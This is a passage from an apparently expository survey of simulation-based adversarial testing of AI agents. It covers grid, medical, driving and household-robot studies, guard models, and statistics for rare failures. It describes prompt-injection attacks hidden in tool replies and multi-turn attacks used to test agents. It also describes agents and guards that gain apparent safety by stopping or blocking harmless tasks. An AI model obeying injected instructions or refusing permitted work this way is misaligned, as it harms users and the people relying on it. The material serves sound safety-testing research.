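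A program built 800 cases from model networks, German measurements of supply and demand, and simulated faults. Every case had to have at least one workable plan. The program then varied the reports the agent received, from complete and accurate to sparse and unreliable. This is closer to random variation than to guided search, because the program didn't target failures.

The score is a form of regret based on the electricity that customers go without over four hours, with more weight for important customers:

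regret = (agent's cost − lowest known cost) / (cost of doing nothing − lowest known cost).

If doing nothing costs 100, the best known plan costs 20 and the agent's plan costs 36, regret is (36 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.2. The program limits the score to between 0 and 1.

| Model | Average regret, accurate reports | Average regret, least reliable reports | Regret at the 95th percentile, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
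| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.065 | 0.158 | 1.000 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.060 | 0.098 | 0.969 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.102 | 0.172 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.060 | 0.089 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.066 | 0.140 | 0.873 |

Every model matched the best known plan in at least half of its runs, but in the worst 5% of runs the result was as bad, or almost as bad, as doing nothing. The averages don't show these cases, which matter most to the people left without power.

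Before a switch closed, a separate guard program calculated the resulting currents and voltages and blocked any action that would break a limit. Over 78,750 runs, the guard rejected 15,706 actions, or about one for every five runs. In simulation, 96.4% of the rejected actions broke a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment. No unsafe action took effect, which Subrahmanyam and Choudhary credit to the guard, not the models. But the guard had access to the exact state of the simulated grid even when the agent's reports were poor. A guard on a real grid would also have to rely on imperfect measurements.

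Conventional methods did better than the language models. With noisy reports, average regret was 0.054 for an idealised version of standard restoration software, 0.060 for a simple rule that takes the best immediate step, and 0.089 for the best language model. The language models tested were small and older, and current ones would probably do better.

The wording of the instructions also affected the models differently. Replacing the full explanation of the task with only a description of the answer format raised Qwen 3B's average regret by 0.668 but lowered Llama's by 0.049.

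Automated disturbances can also show which parts of a grid are most at risk. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), a program disturbed a small simulated grid run by an AI agent built for grid control. The tests showed that the lines and load at one substation were vulnerable.

### Medical questions and simulated patients

In medicine, *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) used automated attackers to test 15 language models. The models answered questions and did not act on patients or records. In one part of the study, an attacker took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and altered them for up to five rounds. It could make changes such as adding an irrelevant story, more wrong options or a physiologically impossible measurement. A wrong answer in any round counted as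 a failure.

The median failure rate was 94%, although the models' median score on the original exam was above 80%. Even the most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of the questions. These figures partly reflect the number of attempts. A model with an independent 43% chance of error in each round would make at least one error in five rounds 94% of the time. Some alterations reverse the question and change the correct answer, so the scoring depends on the attacker getting the alteration right. The study is good evidence that exam scores overstate reliability, but it doesn't show that the models would give bad advice to 94% of patients.

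*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports a test closer to real consultations. The researchers trained an agent on simulated patients, then compared it with the untrained version in interviews where psychiatrists played the patients. The trained agent did better in these interviews and in automated tests. In adversarial cases, training reduced unsafe behaviour but did not eliminate it. In most of the remaining failures, the agent missed warning signs or underestimated how urgently a patient needed care. A filter that looks for harmful text cannot catch these failures, because the harm may come from the agent not asking a necessary question.

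### Inventing dangerous traffic

Vehicles offer more chances to compare simulated failures with real ones. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, built ScenGE, which turns an ordinary traffic scene into a dangerous one:

1. A person describes a harmless scene, such as a car driving round a corner.
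2. The program looks up relevant entries in a collection of 27 driving regulations, 100 questions from driving-licence tests and 14 common types of situation that lead to crashes.
3. A language model uses these to infer one threatening road user, including its type, position and behaviour. It might choose a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck.
4. The program converts the description into code for the CARLA driving simulator. A fixed template helps to keep the scene physically possible.
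5. The simulator adds ten ordinary vehicles and records their movements. The program estimates which four have the most influence on the tested car and the threat.
6. It adjusts part of each of those four vehicles' paths to bring them closer to the tested car and block its view of the threat, while keeping their motion smooth.

In the pedestrian example, one vehicle blocks the next lane, so the car cannot swerve, and another hides the pedestrian. During the test, the adjusted vehicles follow fixed paths and don't react to the car.

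Liu and colleagues mainly tested three controllers trained by trial and error, none of which was a language model. They generated 800 scenarios from eight basic traffic situations with their own method, and did the same with five other methods. The table shows how often the tested cars crashed.

| Method | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| ScenGE | 82.0% |
| ChatScene | 75.1% |
| CARLA's scenario generator | 49.3% |
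| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 44.0% |
| AdvSim | 41.7% |
| Learning-to-Collide | 40.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 31.96% is the difference in percentage points between ScenGE and the average of the five methods it was compared with. The gain is 6.9 points over ChatScene, the best of the five, which is also based on a language model. ScenGE had the highest collision rate in six of the eight situations.

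Removing any one of the three kinds of driving knowledge lowered the collision rate by only 1.5 to 4.6 points, so no single component accounts for much of the result. Adjusting two vehicles gave a collision rate of 80.3%, and adjusting six gave 78.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that too many vehicles behaving strangely may get in each other's way and make the tested car more cautious. In batches, each scenario took about 86 seconds of GPU time, compared with 216 for AdvSim.

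The study doesn't report how many of the collisions a careful driver would have avoided, so some of the 82% may be impossible situations.

The researchers also tested LMDrive, the language-model driver that lost points in ICR-Drive when its directions were paraphrased. Its driving score averaged 87.7 on routes without threats, 83.7 with one threatening road user, and 80.4 with both that road user and the adjusted traffic. The reported spread was about 5 points in the last two conditions, so it is uncertain how much the adjusted traffic added to the drop. These drops are small compared with the other controllers' collision rates.

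Liu and colleagues then tested ScenGE in a second simulator, MetaDrive, and report that it again caused many collisions, but give no figure. This suggests that the method can work with different software, but doesn't establish that a particular failure in CARLA would also occur in MetaDrive. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) applies a stricter standard, treating a failure as valid only if the same scenario causes it in all three of its simulators.

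### Training, a real vehicle and a driver survey

To see whether the scenarios could improve a controller, Liu and colleagues trained one of the three controllers on scenes from eight of the ten routes for each traffic situation and tested it on scenes from the other two. It crashed in 3.1% of test scenes after training with ScenGE, compared with 4.3% after ChatScene and 13.5% to 21.6% after the other methods. The paper's text describes the 3.1% as a reduction, but its table gives it as the collision rate after training. The controller had trained on all eight kinds of situation in the test, so the low rate may not carry over to unfamiliar dangers.

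The original and trained controllers also planned paths from 2,700 images recorded on real roads, all from moments with a possible hazard. The trained controller's paths were 21.7% closer to the recorded paths than the original controller's were. This is encouraging because the images were real, but the controller was not driving, so its choices could not affect the next image. A path can also be safe without matching the recorded one.

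The researchers recreated two generated scenarios on a closed road and ran each 15 times with a real self-driving vehicle. In 11 runs, the vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle. In nine, it failed to change its path for an accelerating scooter during a left turn. These failures happened even though the researchers had made the scenarios easier to keep the tests safe, for example by limiting the vehicle's speed.

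Liu and colleagues call the results definitive evidence that ScenGE finds physical risks and not just simulator faults. The results support that conclusion for the two scenarios and the vehicle tested. But the paper doesn't identify the driving software, so the results don't show whether the controllers tested in simulation would fail in the same way. Two scenarios are also too few to estimate what share of the other 798 would cause failures on a road. Testing some scenarios that the vehicle should pass would have shown whether the simulator can separate dangerous scenes from safe ones.

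In the survey, 30 licensed drivers watched 40 videos of generated scenarios in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated the scenarios an average of 4.77 for plausibility and 4.93 for danger. The scenarios therefore probably do not look absurd, but a plausible scene can still be extremely rare. The drivers also did not rate ordinary traffic or scenes from rival methods for comparison.

### How well simulated failures carry over

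An earlier track test did include some scenarios that had looked safe in simulation, as well as some that had looked unsafe. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a real self-driving car with no language model. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road and hesitated. In the simulation, a program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far it walked before stopping and how long it waited.

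Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and one led to a collision. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. Cases that failed in simulation were thus about nine times as likely to be unsafe on the track as cases that passed. Simulation is therefore a good way to choose which expensive track tests to run, though more than a third of the cases it flagged as unsafe were safe on the track. The tests covered one car and one kind of crossing.

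Simulation can produce false alarms, which are simulated failures that do not happen in reality, and false confidence, which arises when a simulator misses real failures (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*). Both occurred in an experiment with a small physical car, reported in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025). Two conventional driving systems had to follow indoor tracks and avoid obstacles that the researchers had positioned by hand. They failed if the car collided or left the track. In the mixed-reality runs, the physical car drove while a program added virtual objects to its real sensor data.

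| System and track | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based, difficult track | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera-based, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Distance sensor, difficult track | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

When the researchers gave the distance-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality. Its planning and steering worked, so the failures came from its perception, which the simulator had made too easy. This matters for ScenGE because its most striking scenarios depend on what a car can see. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in all three cases, but there were few runs and the car was far simpler than a road vehicle.

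Engineers in the industry report similar problems. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), they said that shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are difficult or costly to simulate. They judged a simulator by how well it suits its purpose, since one that is good enough for testing a planner may be inadequate for testing a camera.

### What a simplified plant leaves out

Researchers cannot check NRT-Bench's results by causing accidents in a real reactor, so the results depend more heavily on the simulator. The simulated plant has only 14 measurements, each alarm responds to just one of them, and a set of rules plays the human supervisor. Lee and colleagues therefore present their findings as evidence about how a team of agents behaves under attack, not about reactor physics.

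Some failures depend less on the physics than others. If a safety adviser approves an action it should reject, a more accurate pressure calculation is unlikely to change that decision. But the consequences could be very different in a real plant. The plant might respond slowly enough for operators to correct the mistake, or an action that looks harmless in the simple model might combine with another fault to cause damage. The 8.7–12.1% failure rates are therefore not estimates for a real control room.

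A more detailed simulator would narrow this gap. The simulated chemical plant in *OperAItor* has 113 variables, eight automatic control loops and 11 independent safety functions, so it can show more of the ways an agent's decisions interact with the plant's equipment. Its results also need careful reading, because a stopped plant loses money but may be safer than one that keeps running with a fault. For nuclear agents, a natural next step would be to repeat the attacks on the detailed simulators that plants use to train human operators, and to put experienced operators through the same sessions for comparison.

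## Does training on discovered failures make agents safer?

A developer who finds a failure can sometimes contain it without changing the agent. In the power-grid experiment, for example, a guard program blocked every switch that would have broken a physical limit. But such a guard needs an exact rule and good measurements, and for many failures the developer has neither. In those cases, the developer can instead train the agent on the failure, hoping that it will also behave better in similar, untested situations. The risk is that training changes how the agent behaves everywhere, including in tasks it already did well.

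### How a failed run becomes training data

Suppose the household robot reaches for a cup and its gripper slips. The robot doesn't notice, moves its empty hand to the table and knocks over a glass. A developer could turn this run into training data as follows:

1. Save the scenario, the random seed and the trace, so that anyone can repeat the failure.
2. Confirm that the scenario is solvable and that the failure check is right.
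3. Find a better action, such as looking at the gripper and trying again, or define a reward that scores whatever the robot tries.
4. Add safe near-matches, which are scenarios that look similar but in which the original action is correct. In this case, the robot really is holding the cup and should carry on.
5. Train the robot on these examples together with ordinary tasks.
6. Test it on new scenarios, including some from a different generator, and on ordinary tasks.

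The developer can use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce the better action from step 3, or reinforcement learning if a reward is available instead. Supervised fine-tuning is simpler, but if an example is wrong, the model learns the wrong behaviour.

The near-matches keep the robot from learning a shortcut. If the robot stops at the end of every training scene with a child in view, it may learn to stop whenever it sees a child, even one asleep across the room. Using a different generator in step 6 guards against another shortcut. If one generator always sends the child in from the left, the robot may learn to watch only the left.

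### Checking that a correction works

The hardest part is often finding the better action, because the trace may not show whether the robot made a bad decision or a good one that failed by chance. In *MAGMA-GEN*, Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026) find out by trying the correction. Their robot uses a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose among ready-made skills such as taking an object or closing a door. The robot makes coffee, does laundry and sorts objects, under rules that can change partway through a task.

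When the robot fails at part of a task, a larger model acts as a coach. The coach reads the record and knows the current goal and rules exactly, which the robot doesn't. It names the decision that probably went wrong and proposes either a replacement or a recovery action to insert afterwards. The program then restores the simulator to that moment, applies the proposal and lets the robot continue, with the same simulated disturbances as before. Each action receives the score

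(continuations that complete this part of the task) / (all continuations tried).

For each situation, the program keeps the action with the highest score, whether it came from the coach or the robot. It discards situations in which no action worked.

Only 54.5% of the coach's 3,114 proposals passed this check, even though the coach was a capable model with privileged information. A developer who trains an agent on plausible corrections without testing them will probably teach it many that don't help.

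Bernat and colleagues collected training data on 180 tasks, fine-tuned the small model on it, and tested the result on 279 other tasks. They used a separate set of 60 tasks to measure how often the robot recovered from injected errors, such as a failed grasp or an object the camera missed. The comparison methods in the first two rows of the table used a 20-billion-parameter model, five times the size of the robot's, to perform the training tasks.

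| Source of training data | Recovered from injected errors | Completed the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, keeping successes | 16.7% | 14.2% |
| Immediate corrections (CLEANER) | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| MAGMA-GEN | 26.3% | 16.8% |
| MAGMA-GEN without trying the corrections | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| MAGMA-GEN without injected errors in training | 14.2% | 12.1% |
| MAGMA-GEN, trying two of the robot's own actions in each situation | 40.0% | 38.4% |

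Trying the corrections made a large difference to both whole-task completion and recovery. MAGMA-GEN's small lead over CLEANER in completing whole tasks could be due to chance, but its lead in recovery is more convincing. On a real robot arm, the version that tried two actions succeeded in 15 of 30 trials, compared with 12 and 11 for two other methods. Bernat and colleagues say this shows that the method can transfer to a real robot, not that it is better than the others.

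These figures measure whether the robot finishes its task, not whether it hurts anyone. A correction that completed the task dangerously would pass the check. To use the method for safety, a developer would have to reject any correction that causes harm, even if it completes the task. The developer also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which is not possible in a real kitchen.

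### Training a guard to look ahead

Some failures develop so slowly that no single action looks wrong. For example, an agent might set up a graphics program that depends on an old version of a driver, the software that controls a graphics card. Several tasks later, it prepares to install a newer driver for another purpose. The update would be harmless on its own, but here it would break the graphics program.

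*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why it trains a separate guard model, VANGUARD, to forecast where a run is heading. The agent receives no training. Before each action, the guard reads the run so far, writes a short forecast of what the agent will do next, and labels the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only an "unsafe" label stops the agent.

The researchers staged the training failures instead of collecting them from the agent they tested. A language model without safety restrictions carried out risky tasks with simulated tools. Some tasks had a harmful goal, some hid malicious instructions in a tool's reply, and others made unintentional planning mistakes likely. The program split each run at important decisions, and GPT-5.5 labelled the part before each split and summarised the part after it. This produced 75,180 examples: 34,100 safe, 22,415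 potentially unsafe and 18,665 unsafe. The safe examples train the guard not to intervene when the agent is acting safely.

During reinforcement learning, the guard's forecast earns

(1 − λ) × (similarity to what really happened) + λ × (average score of the labels based on the forecast).

The setting λ controls how much usefulness counts. With λ at 0.5, a forecast earns 0.7 if its similarity is 0.8 and the labels it leads to score 0.6 on average. A forecast that is accurate about trivial details therefore earns less than one that also helps the guard recognise danger.

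The researchers tested VANGUARD on four test sets from other teams, which is a good check on whether it had only learned the habits of one generator. AgentDojo hides instructions in tool replies, Agent-SafetyBench covers risky tool use, AgentLAB spreads attacks over many turns, and LPS-Bench tests plans whose harm may appear late. The agent was Qwen3-32B in every test. VANGUARD was trained from Qwen3-8B, so the table also includes Qwen3-8B as a guard without the new training.

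| Guard | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo failures | Agent-SafetyBench failures | AgentLAB failures | LPS-Bench failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 16.6% | 29.3% | 28.8% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.8% | 6.6% | 12.8% | 12.3% | 32.3% |
| TS-Guard | 61.9% | 8.0% | 10.2% | 16.3% | 33.2% |
| VANGUARD | 68.0% | 5.4% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 7.5% |

Averaged over the four sets, failures fell from 39.7% without a guard to 16.0% with Qwen3-8B as the guard and 7.1% with VANGUARD. Most of the improvement came from having a guard at all, though the training made a worthwhile difference, especially on LPS-Bench. The paper's headline gain of 5.1 percentage points on ordinary tasks is relative to the average of the other defences. Agents completed the same number of ordinary tasks with VANGUARD as with no guard.

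Training on the extra data alone helped little. When Xiong and colleagues removed the forecasting task from training, the guard let through an average of 14.9% of failures across three of the test sets, compared with 17.1% for Qwen3-8B. With this guard, the agent completed only 52.6% of ordinary tasks. The researchers trained each version once, so some of these differences may not appear if the training is repeated.

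VANGUARD is also limited in how early it can predict failures. When it was given only the first quarter of each run, 49.8% of LPS-Bench runs still ended in failure, compared with 33.2% for Qwen3Guard, an existing guard. VANGUARD's rate fell to 27.9% with half the run and 15.1% with three-quarters. It evidently recognises late risks mainly when it is given more of the run, which is still useful if the harmful action comes at the end.

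### Turning failures into rules

A developer can also respond to a failure by changing a written rule. Dorofeev and colleagues propose a two-player game in a simulated copy of a particular home. An agent or a person could play either role. The hazard seeker arranges possible events, such as where objects stand and how people move, and scores a point when they lead to harm. The rule reviser then tightens the robot's rules, perhaps by banning the gripper from approaching a fragile blue vase from above. In the next round, the hazard seeker must get around the new rule.

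Anyone inspecting the rules could trace each one to the failure that prompted it. The runs could also serve as training data, with many examples near the boundary between safe and dangerous.

The researchers have not yet tested this game. In their pilot study, they checked only whether a model could learn from simulated images to recognise one hazard, a can too close to the edge of a table. They made five videos in a robot simulator, varied the lighting and camera position, and trained the model to classify individual frames.

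The model's precision was 0.99, so about 99 of every 100 warnings were right. Its recall was 0.69, so it missed about 31 of every 100 dangerous frames. Frames from the same video look very similar, so the result comes from few independent examples. Dorofeev and colleagues take the missed cases as a reason to search for difficult scenes near the boundary. That is plausible, but the pilot did not use a hazard seeker to choose scenes, change any rules or have a robot act on the warnings.

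In the proposed game, the hazard seeker scores for causing harm, but the rule reviser earns nothing for letting the robot work, so the reviser could win by banning almost every movement. A better version would test each new rule on ordinary tasks and penalise the reviser for any the robot could no longer do.

### Training drivers on dangerous traffic

The clearest before-and-after comparisons come from simulated driving. In the studies below, language models help create dangerous traffic scenarios, but the driver is a conventional controller trained by reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how a language-model agent would respond to the same kind of training.

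*LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) started with 485 recordings of real traffic. A small language model wrote a program to choose which nearby vehicles should become attackers, then revised it over several rounds based on how often the attacks succeeded. A separate traffic-prediction model proposed paths for these vehicles, and the system picked the paths most likely to cause a collision with the tested car. The attackers' paths changed as the driver learned.

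The researchers trained drivers on 385 of the recordings and tested them on the other 100, with and without attackers. One group trained with only the original traffic. Another trained against two attackers, chosen by a formula that measures how strongly each moving vehicle affects driving risk.

| Training traffic | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary traffic | Crashes, two attackers | Route completed, two attackers |
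|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings only | 22.6% | 74.5% | 45.1% | 65.8% |
| Two attackers chosen by the formula | 19.5% | 61.9% | 37.4% | 53.8% |
| One attacker chosen by the language model's program | 13.3% | 78.6% | 29.9% | 72.8% |
| Two attackers chosen by the language model's program | 8.8% | 75.4% | 23.8% | 70.9% |

Training with two well-chosen attackers cut crashes in ordinary traffic by more than half without reducing the distance covered. This is the best evidence here that practice with dangerous situations can improve ordinary driving. However, the drivers completed slightly less of their routes than after training with one attacker, and Mei and colleagues suggest that the stronger attacks had made them more cautious.

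*VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a model that reads images and text, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more direct role. The model receives a map of the scene and edits the future path of the nearest vehicle, for example to make it cut in or brake suddenly. Other software smooths the path so that a real car could follow it. The driver alternates between these edited scenes and normal traffic.

The researchers paid particular attention to forgetting, in which new training makes a model worse at something it could already do. They trained all the drivers in one simulated town and tested them there and in two others. The table averages results over the three towns. VLM-RL trains without generated attacks, and CAT generates attacks with a model that predicts traffic.

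| Measure | VLM-RL | CAT | VILTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash rate, dangerous traffic | 48% | 57% | 34% |
| Route completed, dangerous traffic | 70% | 63% | 79% |
| Crash rate, ordinary traffic | 25% | 29% | 21% |
| Route completed, ordinary traffic | 85% | 88% | 90% |
| Collisions per km, ordinary traffic | 6.0 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

VILTA's driver mostly kept its skills in ordinary traffic, though it had three times as many collisions per kilometre there as CAT's driver, nearly all because of one unfamiliar town. This rate is hard to interpret because a crash soon after the start, when the car has covered little distance, raises it sharply.

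Training on a larger share of dangerous scenes did not always make the driver safer. With one dangerous scene for every two normal ones, VILTA's driver crashed in 50% of dangerous tests in the training town. With one for every four, it crashed in 27% and also did slightly better in ordinary traffic. Ratios of one to eight and one to sixteen gave similar results to one to four. Chen and colleagues prefer one to eight, but with only three training runs for each setting, the differences among the last three ratios are too small to show which is best.

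### Learning the habits of one generator

The tests with dangerous traffic favour the methods that generated that traffic. In VILTA's tests, its own editing program controlled the attacking vehicles, while CAT's driver had trained against a different kind of attack. In the LLM-attacker study, the same program chose the attackers for both training and testing. The drivers trained with VILTA and LLM-attacker may have learned to handle only one style of attack, so their improvement in ordinary traffic is more persuasive than their improvement under attack.

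Zhang, Xu and Li (2024), in *ChatScene*, came closer to the right test. They fine-tuned a separate copy of one driving agent on scenes from each of five generators, including their own, then tested every copy on unfamiliar routes with scenes from all five. The original agent crashed in 55.9% of the test scenes, the copy trained on ChatScene's scenes in 4.3%, and the best of the other copies in 13.5%.

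Even here, the difference between the generators could be due to ChatScene having supplied about a fifth of the test scenes, which may have favoured the copy trained on its scenes. If the two copies did equally well on the other scenes, a crash rate 46 percentage points higher for the rival copy on ChatScene's scenes would account for the whole gap of 9.2 points. The published results don't separate the scenes by generator, so we can't tell whether this happened. ScenGE's even lower crash rate after training has a related weakness, because its driver had practised every kind of situation in the test.

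It would be fairer to train the driver on four generators and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each generator had served as the test. This would show whether the driver had learned to avoid collisions or only to recognise familiar attacks.

### Safety gained by doing less

An agent can avoid almost any accident by doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that, after long training, their driving agent learned to stop. They therefore checked saved versions of the agent at regular intervals and reported the one with the lowest collision rate among those that completed more than 30% of the route. They chose that minimum because the dangerous event usually came after the first 30%.

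A driver that stopped soon after this point could still qualify. The chosen versions also improved on an overall score that includes route completion. This is some evidence that they didn't simply stop, but the score also rewards fewer collisions. Picking the version with the lowest collision rate during the evaluation probably also makes the 4.3% slightly optimistic.

The driver may have had few better options. It received only its distance from the next point on the route, its speed, its rate of turning and a signal indicating a vehicle ahead. With so little information, it could not steer around a pedestrian approaching from the side. Before penalising an agent for excessive caution, a developer should check that it can observe what it needs to act safely.

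One way to detect inaction is to compare the number of harmful runs with the number of completed tasks. Suppose the household robot completes 80 of 100 tasks and causes harm in 10. After training, it completes 40 and causes harm in 5. The harm rate has halved, but so has the number of completed tasks. There is still one harmful run for every eight completed tasks, so there is no evidence that the robot has become more careful.

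Inaction also seems to explain one of the safety gains in the LLM-attacker study. In ordinary traffic, drivers trained with attackers chosen by the formula crashed less often than those trained on the original recordings (19.5% compared with 22.6%), but they also completed less of their routes. Dividing the crash rate by the share of the route completed gives about 0.31 for the drivers trained with the formula and 0.30 for those trained on the recordings. The figure is 0.12 for drivers trained with two attackers chosen by the language model's program, so inaction doesn't explain their improvement.

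Blocking harmless actions is a guard's equivalent of stopping. When Xiong and colleagues raised λ from 0.5 to 0.75, average failures over three test sets fell from 7.2% to 3.4%, but the number of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 66 to 45. The stricter guard may be worthwhile for an agent that can release toxic gas, but probably not for one that arranges meetings.

The guard's results on the other test sets are harder to judge because only AgentDojo measured performance on ordinary tasks. A guard that stopped every run would score perfectly on LPS-Bench. VANGUARD's low failure rate there would mean more if the researchers had reported how many harmless plans it interrupted.

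### Did the failures themselves make the difference?

An agent may improve after this kind of training simply because it has had more practice. To credit the search for failures, a developer needs to train several copies of the same agent on equal amounts of different extra data:

| Extra training scenarios | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Failures that a search found in this agent | The full effect of the method |
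| Random scenarios from the same generator | Whether searching for failures helps |
| Ordinary tasks | Whether unusual scenarios help |
| Failures that a search found in another agent | Whether the failures must be the agent's own |

All the copies should train for the same number of steps and receive correct actions or rewards in the same way. The developer should repeat the training several times, because chance can affect the result, and test every copy on scenarios from a generator that was not used to train any of them. The developer should count harmful, completed and refused tasks separately.

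Part of MAGMA-GEN's lead may come from having more training data, since it produced 3,769 examples while its main rivals produced at most 2,137. The effect of collecting more could be large. Trying two actions instead of one in each situation raised the share of whole tasks completed by about 20 percentage points, both for MAGMA-GEN and for a rival that learned from a larger model's runs. Trying two actions also lets the program keep the better one, so this gain is not purely an effect of quantity. With the same number of actions, MAGMA-GEN stayed about 10 points ahead of that rival.

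VILTA differs from VLM-RL in its reward as well as its traffic. One part of VILTA's reward encourages the driver to keep a safe distance from the car in front. Without that part, the driver crashed in 60% of dangerous tests in the training town, compared with 57% for VLM-RL. Results varied widely between training runs, but the reward, rather than the generated attacks, may have produced much of VILTA's improvement in that town.

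GenEnv's comparison with a generator that never learned from the agent's results is closer to the right design, but it measured capability, not safety. The LLM-attacker study provides the best evidence on safety that the choice of scenarios matters, because it compared two ways of choosing the same number of attackers. It lacks only a group of drivers trained with randomly chosen attackers, which the researchers could have added because they already used such attackers in testing. In those tests, a random pair caused a crash in 26.9% of scenarios, compared with 50.8% for a pair chosen by the language model's program.

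The closest evidence for language-model agents comes from comparing MAGMA-GEN with and without injected errors in its training data. Adding the errors raised the recovery rate from 14.2% to 26.3%. But the simulator drew those errors at random, so the result supports training in difficult conditions and doesn't show whether searching for the agent's particular weaknesses helps.

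## What can be concluded about the scenarios never tried?

Even after a developer has corrected every known failure, the household robot will meet situations that no test included. The developer can draw conclusions about those situations from the tests only by knowing how the tested scenarios relate to the untested ones. This relation is simplest when the tests are sampled at random, because every scenario the sampler can produce then has a known chance of being tested.

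### When random tests find no failures

Suppose the robot puts a cup on a table in 3,000 random scenarios and never drops it. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is

(1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the runs can't show that. A single failure would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

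Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on how many robots are in use. If 100,000 robots each put down ten cups a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 dropped cups a day. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a carmaker for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n rule, the carmaker would need about 300 million miles without an accident to show with 95% confidence that accidents happen less than once per 100 million miles.

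Existing test sets are far too small for such claims. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public collections of prompts that try to make a model produce harmful text. If a model has no failures on 520 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. For 2,100 prompts, the largest collection the paper reviews, the limit is 0.14%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. The rule is also useful for planning how many runs a test needs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a proposed test of agents that operate computer networks, needs a few hundred runs in each condition to support a claim that damage occurs in under 1% of runs.

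The runs must also be independent. If the 3,000 runs consist of 100 kitchens tried 30 times each, and the robot's failures depend mainly on the kitchen, the tester has only about 100 independent results, so the limit is 3%. For this reason, the formula often doesn't fit developers' published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or near-zero failures. One of OpenAI's results came from repeated attempts at a single task, and one of Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. A report on Google's Gemini used between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the task.

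The limit applies to one version of the agent and one distribution of scenarios. After a developer retrains the robot, the count of clean runs starts again from zero. If the simulator never produces a wet table, 3,000 clean runs provide no evidence about how the robot would perform on one.

### Correcting for a deliberate choice of scenarios

The failure rate found by a search, such as the simulated self-driving truck's 94.6% crash rate, can't replace the missing estimate, because it depends on how intensively the search targeted failures. A search that finds no failures in n runs doesn't give an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate either, because all the runs may have tested the wrong scenarios.

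Importance sampling lets a tester choose dangerous scenarios deliberately and still estimate the natural failure rate. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in use, and f(x) the chance that the agent fails in it. The failure rate in use is

p = sum over all x of P(x) × f(x).

Now suppose the tester picks scenarios with different probabilities, Q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

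p = sum over all x of Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the tester's own scenarios, so the tester can estimate it by running n of them, giving each failure the weight P(x)/Q(x), adding up the weights and dividing by n. On average the estimate is correct, provided that Q(x) is above zero wherever a failure can occur in use.

For example, suppose 1% of tables in real homes are slippery, but the tester makes half of 1,000 test tables slippery. The robot drops the cup on 100 of the 500 slippery tables and on none of the dry ones. The raw failure rate is 10%. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated rate in use is

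100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.2%.

A random batch of 1,000 runs would include about ten slippery tables and two drops, and about one batch in seven would include no drops. The weighted estimate varies much less because it is based on 100 failures.

However, one drop on a dry table would have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and would double the estimate to about 0.4%. The risk of a misleading estimate grows if the tester runs too few tests in ordinary conditions. Suppose the robot drops the cup on one dry table in 500, so that its true failure rate is about 0.4%, but only ten of the 1,000 test tables are dry. In 98% of such experiments, none of the ten dry runs fails and the estimate is about 0.2%, half the true rate. In most of the others, a single dry failure with a weight of 99 raises the estimate above 10%. The method is right on average, but its estimate is usually too low. *Rare Event Estimation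 via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even when the test produces many failures.

A simple way to limit the weights is to draw some of the scenarios from the natural distribution, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does in tests of language models. If a tenth of the scenarios come from that distribution, Q(x) is always at least a tenth of P(x), so no weight P(x)/Q(x) can exceed 10.

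### What importance sampling has achieved

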